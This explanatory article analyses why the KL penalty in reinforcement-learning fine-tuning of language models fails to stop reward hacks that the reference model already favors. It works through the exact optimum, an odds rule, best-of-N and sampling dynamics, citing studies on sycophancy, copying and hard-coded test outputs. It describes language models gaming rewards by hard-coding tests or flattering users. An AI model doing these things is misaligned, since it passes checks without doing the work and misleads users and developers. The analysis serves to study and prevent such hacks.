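# Why KL regularization misses reward hacks that a language model already favors

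## What is the KL penalty and what is it meant to prevent?

KL regularization is a technique used in training language models with reinforcement learning. The model is trained to write answers that earn a high score, and a penalty lowers the model's score as it moves away from an earlier, frozen model, usually the one it started from. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers adopted it because their scores are imperfect, and a model trained hard to maximize them tends to find answers that score well without being good. The penalty protects against strange exploits that the frozen model would almost never produce, but it does much less to prevent bad habits that the frozen model already has, such as agreeing with whatever the user believes.

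### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing one, and repeating. In pretraining, it learns those probabilities by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Most developers next apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes last, the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the ones that scored well. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

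The score can come from a model of human preferences. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked through the whole sequence at OpenAI. They took pretrained models in the style of GPT-3, fine-tuned them on Reddit posts paired with the posters' own summaries, and hired people to pick the better of two summaries. From about 65,000 such choices they trained a reward model, a network that gives a summary $y$ of a post $x$ a single number $r(x,y)$. Training fits these numbers so that the gap between two of them predicts the human choice:

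$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then trained the policy to write summaries that the reward model rated highly. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had SFT but no reinforcement learning.

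When answers can be checked automatically, a program can score them. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, scores a math answer +1 if it matches the known solution and −1 otherwise. Code is often checked with unit tests, which run the model's program on sample inputs and compare the outputs with expected values.

Reinforcement learning maximizes a proxy reward, a score that stands in for what the developers want. A reward hack earns the proxy reward without doing what the developers want. For example, if a task asks for a function that sorts any list, but the only test uses [3, 1, 2], a function that always returns [1, 2, 3] will pass.

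### The objective

With the penalty included, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the average proxy reward, taken over prompts $x$ from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and over answers $y$ that the trained model $\pi_\theta$ itself writes. In the second, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, the frozen model from which the penalty measures distance. The coefficient $\beta$ is the price of that distance, so a larger $\beta$ holds the model closer. A value of $\beta$ means something only next to the scale of the reward: 0.1 is a heavier charge when rewards run from −1 to 1 than when they run from −10 to 10. The divergence is an average log-ratio, measured in nats (units of the natural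 logarithm):

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so the training code estimates the divergence from the answers it samples. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the code applies the score once, at the end of the answer, and the penalty at every token, as the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that token.

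The sum is easy to do by hand in a toy case with three possible answers. A user asserts something false and asks the model to confirm it. The model can correct the user, agree, or output gibberish that the reward model scores too highly. The table shows the reference model and two trained models, both of which are 40 percentage points less likely than the reference model to correct the user.

| Answer | Reference model | Trained model that drifted to agreement | Trained model that drifted to gibberish |
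|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Agrees | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Gibberish | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| KL from the reference | 0 | 0.34 nats | 1.31 nats |

For the drift to agreement, the sum is 0.19 ln(0.19/0.59) + 0.80 ln(0.80/0.40) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.01). The terms are about −0.22, 0.55 and 0, and they add to 0.34 if rounded only at the end. For the drift to gibberish, the last term is 0.41 ln(0.41/0.01) = 1.52, and the sum is about 1.3. With $\beta$ = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.03 points of reward for the drift to agreement and 0.13 for the drift to gibberish, although both move the same amount of probability.

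The order of the two models in the KL divergence matters. The sum is weighted by the trained model's probabilities, so the penalty depends on the answers the trained model now writes, and answers it has stopped writing add nothing. A model that always corrected the user would have a divergence of only ln(1/0.59), or 0.53 nats, even though it had given up two of its three answers. With the order reversed, the divergence would be infinite. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Nathan Lambert points out that SFT minimizes a divergence of this reversed kind, measured from the example data, which forces the model to cover everything in the examples. The order used in reinforcement learning lets a model narrow its output with little penalty but penalizes it for writing answers that the reference model rarely writes. If the trained model writes an answer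 to which the reference model gives probability zero, the penalty is infinite.

### Why researchers introduced it

The penalty came to sequence models from control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs, then used reinforcement learning to teach it rules of melody, such as staying in key. They knew these rules didn't fully describe good music, so they kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalized divergence from it, to preserve what the network had learned from real songs and to keep its output varied. (They divided the reward by a constant $c$ instead of multiplying the penalty by $\beta$. The two forms have the same optimum when $c = \beta$, and they used $c = 0.5$ for their melodies.) A comparison model trained on the rules alone ended up writing notes that had an average probability of about 0.026 under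 the original network, roughly what random choice among the 38 possible actions would yield.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a large pretrained Transformer, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They used it to encourage variety and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their story-continuation tasks, labelers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained a model to maximize a sentiment score without the penalty, its samples included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" For the story tasks, they varied $\beta$ during training to keep the divergence near a target of 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. Lambert notes that later practice mostly returned to a small fixed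 $\beta$.

A bug in the same project produced a model whose writing was fluent but bad. A code change reversed the reward, but training still pushed the model toward natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent.

A year later, Stiennon and colleagues repeated two of these reasons: the KL penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. Only the second reason concerns reward hacking. A reward model learns from comparisons between samples from existing models. Its scores are unreliable for outputs far from those samples, and optimization will favor the outputs it scores too high.

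### The assumption about where exploits lie

This argument holds if the exploits are improbable under the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, comes close to stating this premise when it says the policy is penalized for raising the probability of responses "that the reference policy considered unlikely". The argument doesn't cover bad answers that are already likely under the reference model. Some exploits do fit the premise. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, Lambert gives the example of a model that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model overrates them. But the chapter also lists verbose, confident answers that are no more helpful, and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. These are ordinary text, so the reward model's training data will contain plenty of examples.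 The reward model may be scoring them exactly as the labelers did, in which case the error is in the labels and staying close to familiar text doesn't correct it.

The founding papers already contain cases of this kind. Jaques and colleagues also trained a network to write chemical formulas, and found that it could exploit the reward with long chains of carbon, "CCCCC...", which score unrealistically well on one measure of drug quality. They added a penalty on long carbon runs to block this. The final model, trained with $c$ = 2.85, still favored simple, carbon-heavy molecules, which they attributed partly to carbon being highly likely under the original network. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they report no carbon counts before or after training and no molecule run without the KL term.

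Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarization models copied much more from the source after reinforcement learning. The share of summaries that opened with the source's first three words rose from 1.3% to 28.3% for Reddit posts and from 10.4% to 77.6% for news articles. The penalty was on throughout, at $\beta$ = 0.03 for Reddit and 0.1 for news. Nobody had told the labelers to mark copying down, and they could check a copied sentence quickly. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model sometimes copied, and that training reinforced this because the copied summaries were accurate. It is debatable whether copying counts as a hack, since it made the summaries truthful, but the researchers wanted a different kind of summary. They report no copying rate for a run without the penalty, so it is unclear how much the penalty slowed the rise.

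Their results suggest that the starting rate alone doesn't determine how much copying reinforcement learning produces. When they applied SFT first, the model opened with copied words about as often as the pretrained one (1.5% and 9.4%), but reinforcement learning raised this only to 7.9% and 16.6%.

### Which model serves as the reference

Ziegler and colleagues used the pretrained model as the reference in their news and Reddit experiments. Stiennon and colleagues used the SFT model instead, which has become the common choice. Some work still uses the base model, including *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) in its analysis of pass-or-fail rewards.

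The choice of reference model determines which habits the trained model can keep without a penalty. Suppose a base model hard-codes test outputs in 1% of its programs, and SFT on careless examples raises that to 20%. If the SFT model is the reference, keeping the rate at 20% adds nothing to the KL penalty, while raising or lowering it does. So a behavior that the reference model "already favors" may come from the developers' own fine-tuning a few weeks earlier rather than from pretraining.

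### Use of the penalty in 2025 and 2026

Several prominent recipes for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks have dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* removes it on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started, which makes the restriction unnecessary. The recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's score on a mathematics competition to 50%, compared with 30% using the standard method, but the paper's step-by-step breakdown of that gain does not include removing the penalty. Lambert shows a run with no penalty ($\beta$ = 0), started directly from the open base model OLMo-2-7B, with a healthy reward curve over about a million episodes. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose zero.

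The latest reports from the large Chinese developers show a similar pattern, with some variation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL term in its objective but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also uses KL divergence to merge models. DeepSeek trains specialists by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then trains one final model to minimize its KL divergence from more than ten of them. Because these teachers have already been through reinforcement learning, any hack a teacher picked up would be part of the final model's target. According to Lambert, Moonshot AI uses no KL penalty and no reference model in its recipes from K2 to *Kimi K3* (2026). The GLM-5 team also removed the KL term to speed up improvement.

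Other recipes keep the KL penalty. The open-source training code open-instruct applies a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on catalytic materials, keeps its model close to the SFT model to avoid degraded language and "exploitative outputs". Lambert explains the split by arguing that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. That seems right for a math problem with one known answer, but less obviously right for a program checked by a handful of tests.

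The objective printed in a paper does not reliably show whether a KL penalty was used in training. *DeepTool* (2026) includes the KL term in its objective but sets the coefficient to 0.0. Papers also use "KL penalty" for a different quantity, the distance from the model that generated the current batch of answers. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that its baseline collapsed without this second kind of penalty when rewards were sparse. This penalty stabilizes each training step but does not keep the model close to its starting point. Lambert sees the field's attention shifting toward this kind of control as agents take on longer tasks.

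Even with $\beta$ = 0, improbable behavior is harder to reinforce, because most of these algorithms clip each update, which limits how far it can raise a token's probability. *DAPO* shows that under the usual limit of 20%, a token at 0.01 can reach only 0.012 in one update, while a token at 0.9 is effectively unconstrained. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% for this reason.

We know little about how closed laboratories train their models. *DAPO* states that reports on leading reasoning models conceal key training details, citing OpenAI's o1 as an example. Claims about the penalty's effect therefore rest on open models and the few experiments that closed laboratories have chosen to describe.

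## What does the penalty charge for a behavior the model already shows?

The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution. We can use it to calculate how common a behavior will become, given how often the reference model shows it, how much extra reward it earns, and β.

### The exact solution

Take one prompt $x$, and suppose the trained model can adopt any probabilities over answers whatsoever. The distribution that maximizes reward minus penalty is

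$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this is the maximum, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \ln\big(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big) + \beta \ln Z(x)$, and substitute that into the objective. For any candidate model $\pi$, the objective becomes

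$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The second contains a KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best candidate is $\pi^*$. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to control theory, where Kappen and Todorov published versions in 2005 and 2007. Language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

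The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. A smaller β makes each point of reward stronger evidence, but an answer with a low prior still needs a lot of reward to overtake one with a high prior.

$Z(x)$ cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a study of image generators, write the comparison as

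$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

In the earlier toy case, the reference rates were 59% for correcting the user, 40% for agreeing and 1% for gibberish. Suppose agreement and gibberish both score 0.2 points more than a correction, and β is 0.1. At the optimum, the model corrects the user 16% of the time, agrees 82% of the time and writes gibberish 2% of the time. Agreement is still forty times as likely as gibberish because both get the same reward, which preserves their original ratio.

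GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that lowering β does not change such a ratio. They were studying variety among good answers, but the same fact applies to reward hacks, especially when the reward is pass or fail, because a hard-coded program that passes the tests then gets the same reward as a genuine solution.

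Suppose a reference model solves a programming problem honestly 20% of the time, hard-codes the outputs 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. As β shrinks toward zero, the failures disappear and the two kinds of passing program keep their two-to-one ratio, so hard-coding rises from 10% to 33%. On a harder problem, where honest solutions start at 1% and hard-coding still starts at 10%, hard-coding rises to 91%. Hard-coding earns no more reward than an honest solution in either case. It grows because it replaces failures, and it dominates on the harder problem because the reference model rarely solved that problem honestly.

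### The odds rule

A behavior such as agreeing with the user covers a huge number of different answers. Any particular 200-word answer has a tiny probability, so what matters is the total probability of all the answers that show the behavior. Call this total $p$, the behavior's prior probability. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers that show the behavior, and $m_0$ the average over its answers that don't. Adding up the exact solution within each group gives weights of $p\,m_1$ and $(1-p)\,m_0$, so the behavior's rate at the optimum, $q$, satisfies

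$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the behavior's odds. A rate of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. Training multiplies these odds by the factor $m_1/m_0$. If all answers with the behavior get the same reward, and all answers without it get a reward lower by $\Delta$, this factor is $e^{\Delta/\beta}$.

Suppose the reward gap is twice β, so the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. A behavior that starts at a rate of 30% rises to 76%, because its odds go from 0.43 to 3.17. A behavior that starts at one in a million rises to about 7 in a million, even though it earns the same extra reward under the same penalty. The penalty somewhat restrains the common behavior, since without it the optimum would show that behavior every time. Even so, the common behavior now appears in most answers, while a developer reading samples would probably never see the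 rare one.

The factor doesn't depend on whether the behavior is good or bad. A useful habit and a harmful one with the same prior and the same reward will grow by the same amount. If their rewards are equal but the harmful one started out more common, it will still be more common afterwards.

Rarity is a weaker defense when the gap is a large multiple of β. With a gap of 1 point and a β of 0.05, the factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the exact optimum would produce even the one-in-a-million behavior more than 99% of the time. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove more generally, in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, that for any fixed β, a large enough gap puts nearly all the probability on the best-scoring group of answers. When β is very small, even trivial gaps matter. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of weak regularization, a gap of 0.002 points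 gives a factor of $e^2$.

### The least it costs to change a behavior's rate

We can also ask how far a model has to move from the reference to change a behavior's rate from $p$ to $q$. The divergence splits exactly into parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \left[q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right] + q\,K_1 + (1-q)\,K_0$$

The bracket covers the change in the behavior's overall rate. $K_1$ is the divergence between the two models restricted to answers that show the behavior, and $K_0$ is the same for the remaining answers. Neither can be negative. A model can keep both at zero by scaling the probability of every answer in a group by the same factor, which leaves the relative probabilities within the group unchanged. The bracket is therefore the minimum penalty for the change in rate, and Dymetman proves that only this scaling achieves it.

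Raising a behavior's rate from 30% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79 nats. Raising it from one in a million to 90% requires at least 12.1 nats. The table gives this minimum for several starting rates, along with the effect of a factor of $e^2$.

| Rate in the reference model | Rate at the optimum if the reward gap is 2β | Least KL needed to reach 90% | Reward gap at which the optimum is 90% |
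|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 7 in a million | 12.1 nats | 16.0β |
| 1% | 7% | 3.8 nats | 6.8β |
| 10% | 45% | 1.8 nats | 4.4β |
| 30% | 76% | 0.79 nats | 3.0β |
| 50% | 88% | 0.37 nats | 2.2β |

The last column follows from the odds rule. To reach 90%, the gap divided by β must equal the change in log odds. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* uses the same relation to show how little we can infer from β alone. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a target pass rate of 90% requires a β of 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. A single β for a whole training run therefore sets a different limit on each behavior, and the limit is loosest for behaviors that are already common.

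These divergences are small next to the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues aimed for in their story-continuation models. Ten nats is about twelve times the divergence needed to move from 30% to 90%, but less than the divergence needed to move from one in a million to 90%. The increase is also easy to miss in training logs, which usually report the divergence averaged over all prompts. If users assert something false in 5% of prompts, and the model's rate of agreement on those prompts goes from 30% to 90%, the average can rise by as little as 0.04 nats.

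The harder programming problem shows that the KL penalty can be larger for an honest answer than for a hack. A model that always shows a behavior with prior $p$ has a divergence of at least $-\ln p$ from the reference model. The minimum is therefore 4.6 nats for always solving the problem honestly, which has a prior of 1%, and 2.3 nats for always hard-coding, which has a prior of 10%. A model that always passes but keeps the reference model's own mix of passing programs has a divergence of only 2.2 nats. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calls this the filtered model and proves that no other distribution that always passes is closer to the reference. On this problem, the filtered model hard-codes 91% of the time.

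### Which behaviors grow most

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, express the change in a behavior as a covariance. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. (They use β for the inverse of the penalty's coefficient; the formulas here are converted.) Their Theorem 1 is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)$$

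The proof starts from the average of $g$ at the optimum, which is the reference model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by $Z(x)$, the reference model's average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtracting the reference model's average of $g$ leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model, divided by $Z(x)$. The behavior therefore increases if the reference model's answers that show it tend to have above-average values of $e^{r/\beta}$. The right-hand side can be measured before training, using the reward function and samples from the reference model.

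For a behavior that is either present or absent, their Corollary 2 reduces this to

$$q - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$$

This is the odds rule in another form. With $p = 0.3$, $m_1 = e^2$ and $m_0 = 1$, it gives a rise of 46 percentage points, from 30% to 76%. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of $g$ under the reference model, which measures how much the model's answers to this prompt differ in the behavior. The rise is small near $p = 0$, where the reward has few answers with the behavior to multiply, and near $p = 1$, where almost all answers already show it. When $m_1/m_0 = e^2$, the rise is largest for a prior of about 27%.

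Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively safe from amplification, because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. That holds when the factor $m_1/m_0$ is moderate but fails when it is comparable to $1/p$, because a large enough factor makes up for any prior above zero. The practical advice still seems right, since a model that agrees with a false claim 0.1% of the time has much less to amplify than one that agrees 30% of the time.

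When β is large compared with the differences in reward, the change is approximately $p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward, divided by β. The average scores of agreeing and correcting answers are then enough to predict the direction of the change. They may not be enough when β is smaller, because the exponential gives so much weight to the best-scoring answers.

Suppose all corrections score 0.1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1%, which use an especially effective kind of flattery, score 1. Corrections have the higher average score, 0.1 compared with 0.01. With β = 1, agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 28%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 97%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers use that kind of flattery. A developer who compared average scores would have expected agreement to fall at either setting. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar counterexample, and also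 find that the distribution of real reward-model scores can be skewed differently for agreeing and correcting answers.

### The same effect without training

Best-of-N sampling is a useful comparison because it involves no training and no penalty. The reference model writes $N$ answers, and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. If every answer with the behavior outscores every answer without it, the user sees an answer without the behavior only when all $N$ answers lack it. For a behavior that appears in 30% of the reference model's answers and $N$ = 4, the probability of this is $0.7^4$, or 24%. The behavior's rate therefore rises to 76%, the same as with a factor of $e^2$.

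Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of best-of-N is at most $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is 0.64 nats for $N$ = 4. Researchers had commonly treated this formula as exact. The paper gives the example of a model with two equally likely answers, where the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large $N$ becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to come up twice.

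For the 30% behavior, the KL divergence is between 0.45 and 0.64 nats. The lower value is the minimum needed to go from 30% to 76%, and it applies if the reward model scores all answers with the behavior equally, does the same for all answers without it, and ties are broken at random. Any divergence above that comes from ranking the answers within each group. Picking the best of four answers is mild optimization by most standards, but it is enough to make an occasional behavior the usual one.

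For rare behaviors, best-of-N and the KL-regularized objective differ somewhat. Best-of-4 raises a one-in-a-million behavior to 4 in a million, while a factor of $e^2$ raises it to 7, and best-of-N would need about 1.4 million draws to reach 76%. Best-of-N also depends only on how answers rank, not on the size of the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in a behavior's frequency under best-of-N is $N$ times the covariance between the behavior and $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the given one. A behavior that outscores the alternatives by a hundredth of a point therefore gains as much as one that outscores them by ten points. Under the KL-regularized objective, the smaller gap would increase the behavior much less.

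### When the reward opposes the habit

Sometimes the reward is right and the reference model is wrong. Suppose the reference model agrees with false claims 70% of the time and the reward favors corrections by 2β. The odds of agreement then shrink by a factor of $e^2$, so agreement falls to 24% and corrections rise from 30% to 76%. This is the earlier calculation with agreement and correction swapped, so the same penalty that preserved some honest answers there preserves some sycophantic ones here.

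Reducing a habit from 70% to 5% takes a reward gap of 3.8β and a KL divergence of at least 0.96 nats, more than the 0.79 nats needed to amplify a bad habit from 30% to 90%. The divergence depends heavily on the reference model. If developers first use SFT to reduce the habit to 10% and then freeze that model as the reference, reaching 5% takes only 0.02 nats. With finite rewards and any β above zero, the exact optimum never removes a habit completely.

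He and colleagues argue that, for image generators, the reference model is usually worse than the model developers hope to train, so a penalty for moving away from it slows improvement. In a small demonstration, they trained a diffusion model (the type of network behind most image generators) on a simple landscape with several separate regions of high reward. The model stayed too close to its starting point to gain reward when β was large, and collapsed onto a few of the good regions when β was small.

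*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) provides some evidence from language models too. It tested values of β from 0.001 to 0.3 on a half-billion-parameter model, using the initial model as the reference. At β = 0.3 in a mathematical domain, at least one of eight sampled answers was correct on only 21% of problems. The paper's method, which rehearses correct solutions found during training, reached 82%. The methods differ in more than the penalty, so not all of the gap is due to β. In a planning domain, the initial model already produced a wide range of solutions, so staying close to it at the same β did no visible harm. At least one of eight answers was correct on 83% of problems, compared with 80% for the rehearsal method, and solutions were as varied as the initial model's.

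### How real training departs from the optimum

These formulas describe a perfectly trained model that can set the probabilities for each prompt independently. PPO and GRPO, two widely used algorithms for this kind of training, only approximate the objective. They also start at the reference model and stop well before they are guaranteed to reach the optimum, which matters most for rare behaviors.

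In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model how quickly GRPO moves probability between good and bad answers. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the worst case, where the checker rewards every bad answer and no good ones, the share $p$ of bad answers grows at a rate proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. By this formula, a bad behavior that appears in 30% of answers grows nearly 100 million times as fast as one that appears in one in a million. A behavior that starts at exactly zero stays there. The basic version of their model has no KL term, so rare exploits are slow to take hold even without a penalty. In a training run of ordinary length, the language model may never find an exploit that would dominate at the exact optimum, but a bad behavior that is already common gets reinforced from the first batch.

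A network also can't represent every possible distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows the effect with three-token sequences, which pass if the first and last tokens match. Nine sequences pass. The trained model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. The exact optimum would keep the nine sequences in their original proportions, but at β = 0.1 the trained model put 97% of its probability on one sequence, the same token three times, which a model can produce just by copying. In the programming example, training may therefore change the ratio of hard-coded to honest solutions. Whichever kind is easier for the network to produce consistently could take over, and for difficult problems that seems more likely to be the hard-coded kind.

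The largest departure from the formulas may come from shared parameters. The formulas treat each prompt separately, but an update for one prompt also changes the model's answers to others. Huang and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, reinforcing one answer changes the log-probability of another in proportion to the overlap between their gradients (the directions of parameter change that make each answer more likely). Among correct solutions to math problems, they found much more overlap between solutions that used the same method than between those that used different ones. They compared only answers to the same prompt and did not study reward hacks, but a habit such as deferring to the user probably produces some overlap across prompts.

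Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, provide an example of a habit that does spread. They start from a version of the covariance identity that holds for each training step, however imperfect the algorithm. For any trait that we can read off the answer itself,

$$\text{change in the trait's average} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}\!\left(\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)},\; g(x,y)\right)$$

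where $\pi_t$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ are the model before and after the step. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues is the special case of one step that goes all the way from the reference model to the optimum.

Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with prompts that included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions in the training prompts were right, and measured sycophancy before and during training as the effect of a wrong suggestion on the model's choice. They give no KL coefficient in their main description of the setup and did not vary any penalty, so we can't learn from the experiment how much a penalty would have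 slowed the change. The equation closely matched the measured sycophancy, but this mostly confirms that their sampling was accurate, because the equation is true by construction.

When the training suggestions were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. A suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so following suggestions often earned reward in training. It never earned reward on prompts where the suggestion was wrong, and on those prompts the exact optimum, computed separately for each prompt, would have made following the suggestion less common than before training.

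## Does the starting probability decide which exploit is learned?

The exact optimum can favor behaviors that a training run never finds. The algorithm learns only from answers the model has written, so a behavior has to appear in the samples before training can reinforce it. This is a second reason the starting rate matters, and it applies with or without a KL penalty.

### How sampling limits what training can find

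GRPO compares the answers within a group, so the model learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. Suppose each group has eight answers and only a certain hack earns any reward. If the model starts out using the hack 30% of the time, 94% of groups contain at least one example to reinforce. At a starting rate of 3.5%, 25% of groups do, and at 0.5%, 4% do. At one in a million, only one group in 125,000 contains the hack, and a run that samples eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts has about a 15% chance of producing it at least once.

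The KL penalty makes little difference at this stage. It pulls each behavior toward its rate in the reference model, and a behavior that training hasn't yet reinforced is still close to that rate.

Once training reinforces a behavior, the model samples it more often, which gives training more examples to reinforce. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". The frequency of a fairly rare behavior can therefore show no visible change for many steps and then rise quickly.

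A trait with zero starting probability can't spread, however well it would score. Soubki and colleagues illustrate this with a lookup table in place of a language model. The table held 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts, and they trained it by GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward depended only on a hidden quality score. Traits that were more common among high-quality answers still spread, those more common among poor answers declined, and a trait that no answer had could do neither. A real language model gives every string some probability, so in practice learning a behavior depends on whether the run samples it often enough.

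### Raising and lowering the prior directly

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) changed how often four open models from Alibaba's Qwen family initially wrote an exact line from the film *Forrest Gump*. To raise the rate, they fine-tuned a copy of each model on film quotes, with the target line making up 20% of the examples. They fine-tuned another copy to make the line less likely. They then applied reinforcement learning to the unmodified models and both kinds of fine-tuned copy.

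The reward was sparse. An answer scored 0 unless it contained the whole line. If it did, it scored 1 minus up to half a point for extra words. The objective includes a KL penalty, but Clay and colleagues don't give its strength or report a run without it. The table shows how often each model wrote the line, measured on 10,000 samples.

| Model | Unmodified, before → after | Raised by SFT, before → after |
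|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

All four suppressed copies started at 0.00% and stayed there. The unmodified Qwen2-7B learned the line almost perfectly, but only after about 40 steps without visible progress. Clay and colleagues describe the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B as having failed entirely, and their reward curve for it stays flat at zero. That is hard to reconcile with a final rate of 10%, but the model clearly didn't learn the line as Qwen2-7B did. The two runs of Qwen3-1.7B are the most informative comparison because they use the same underlying model. Raising its starting rate from 0.48% to 14% increased its final rate from 10% to 98.7%.

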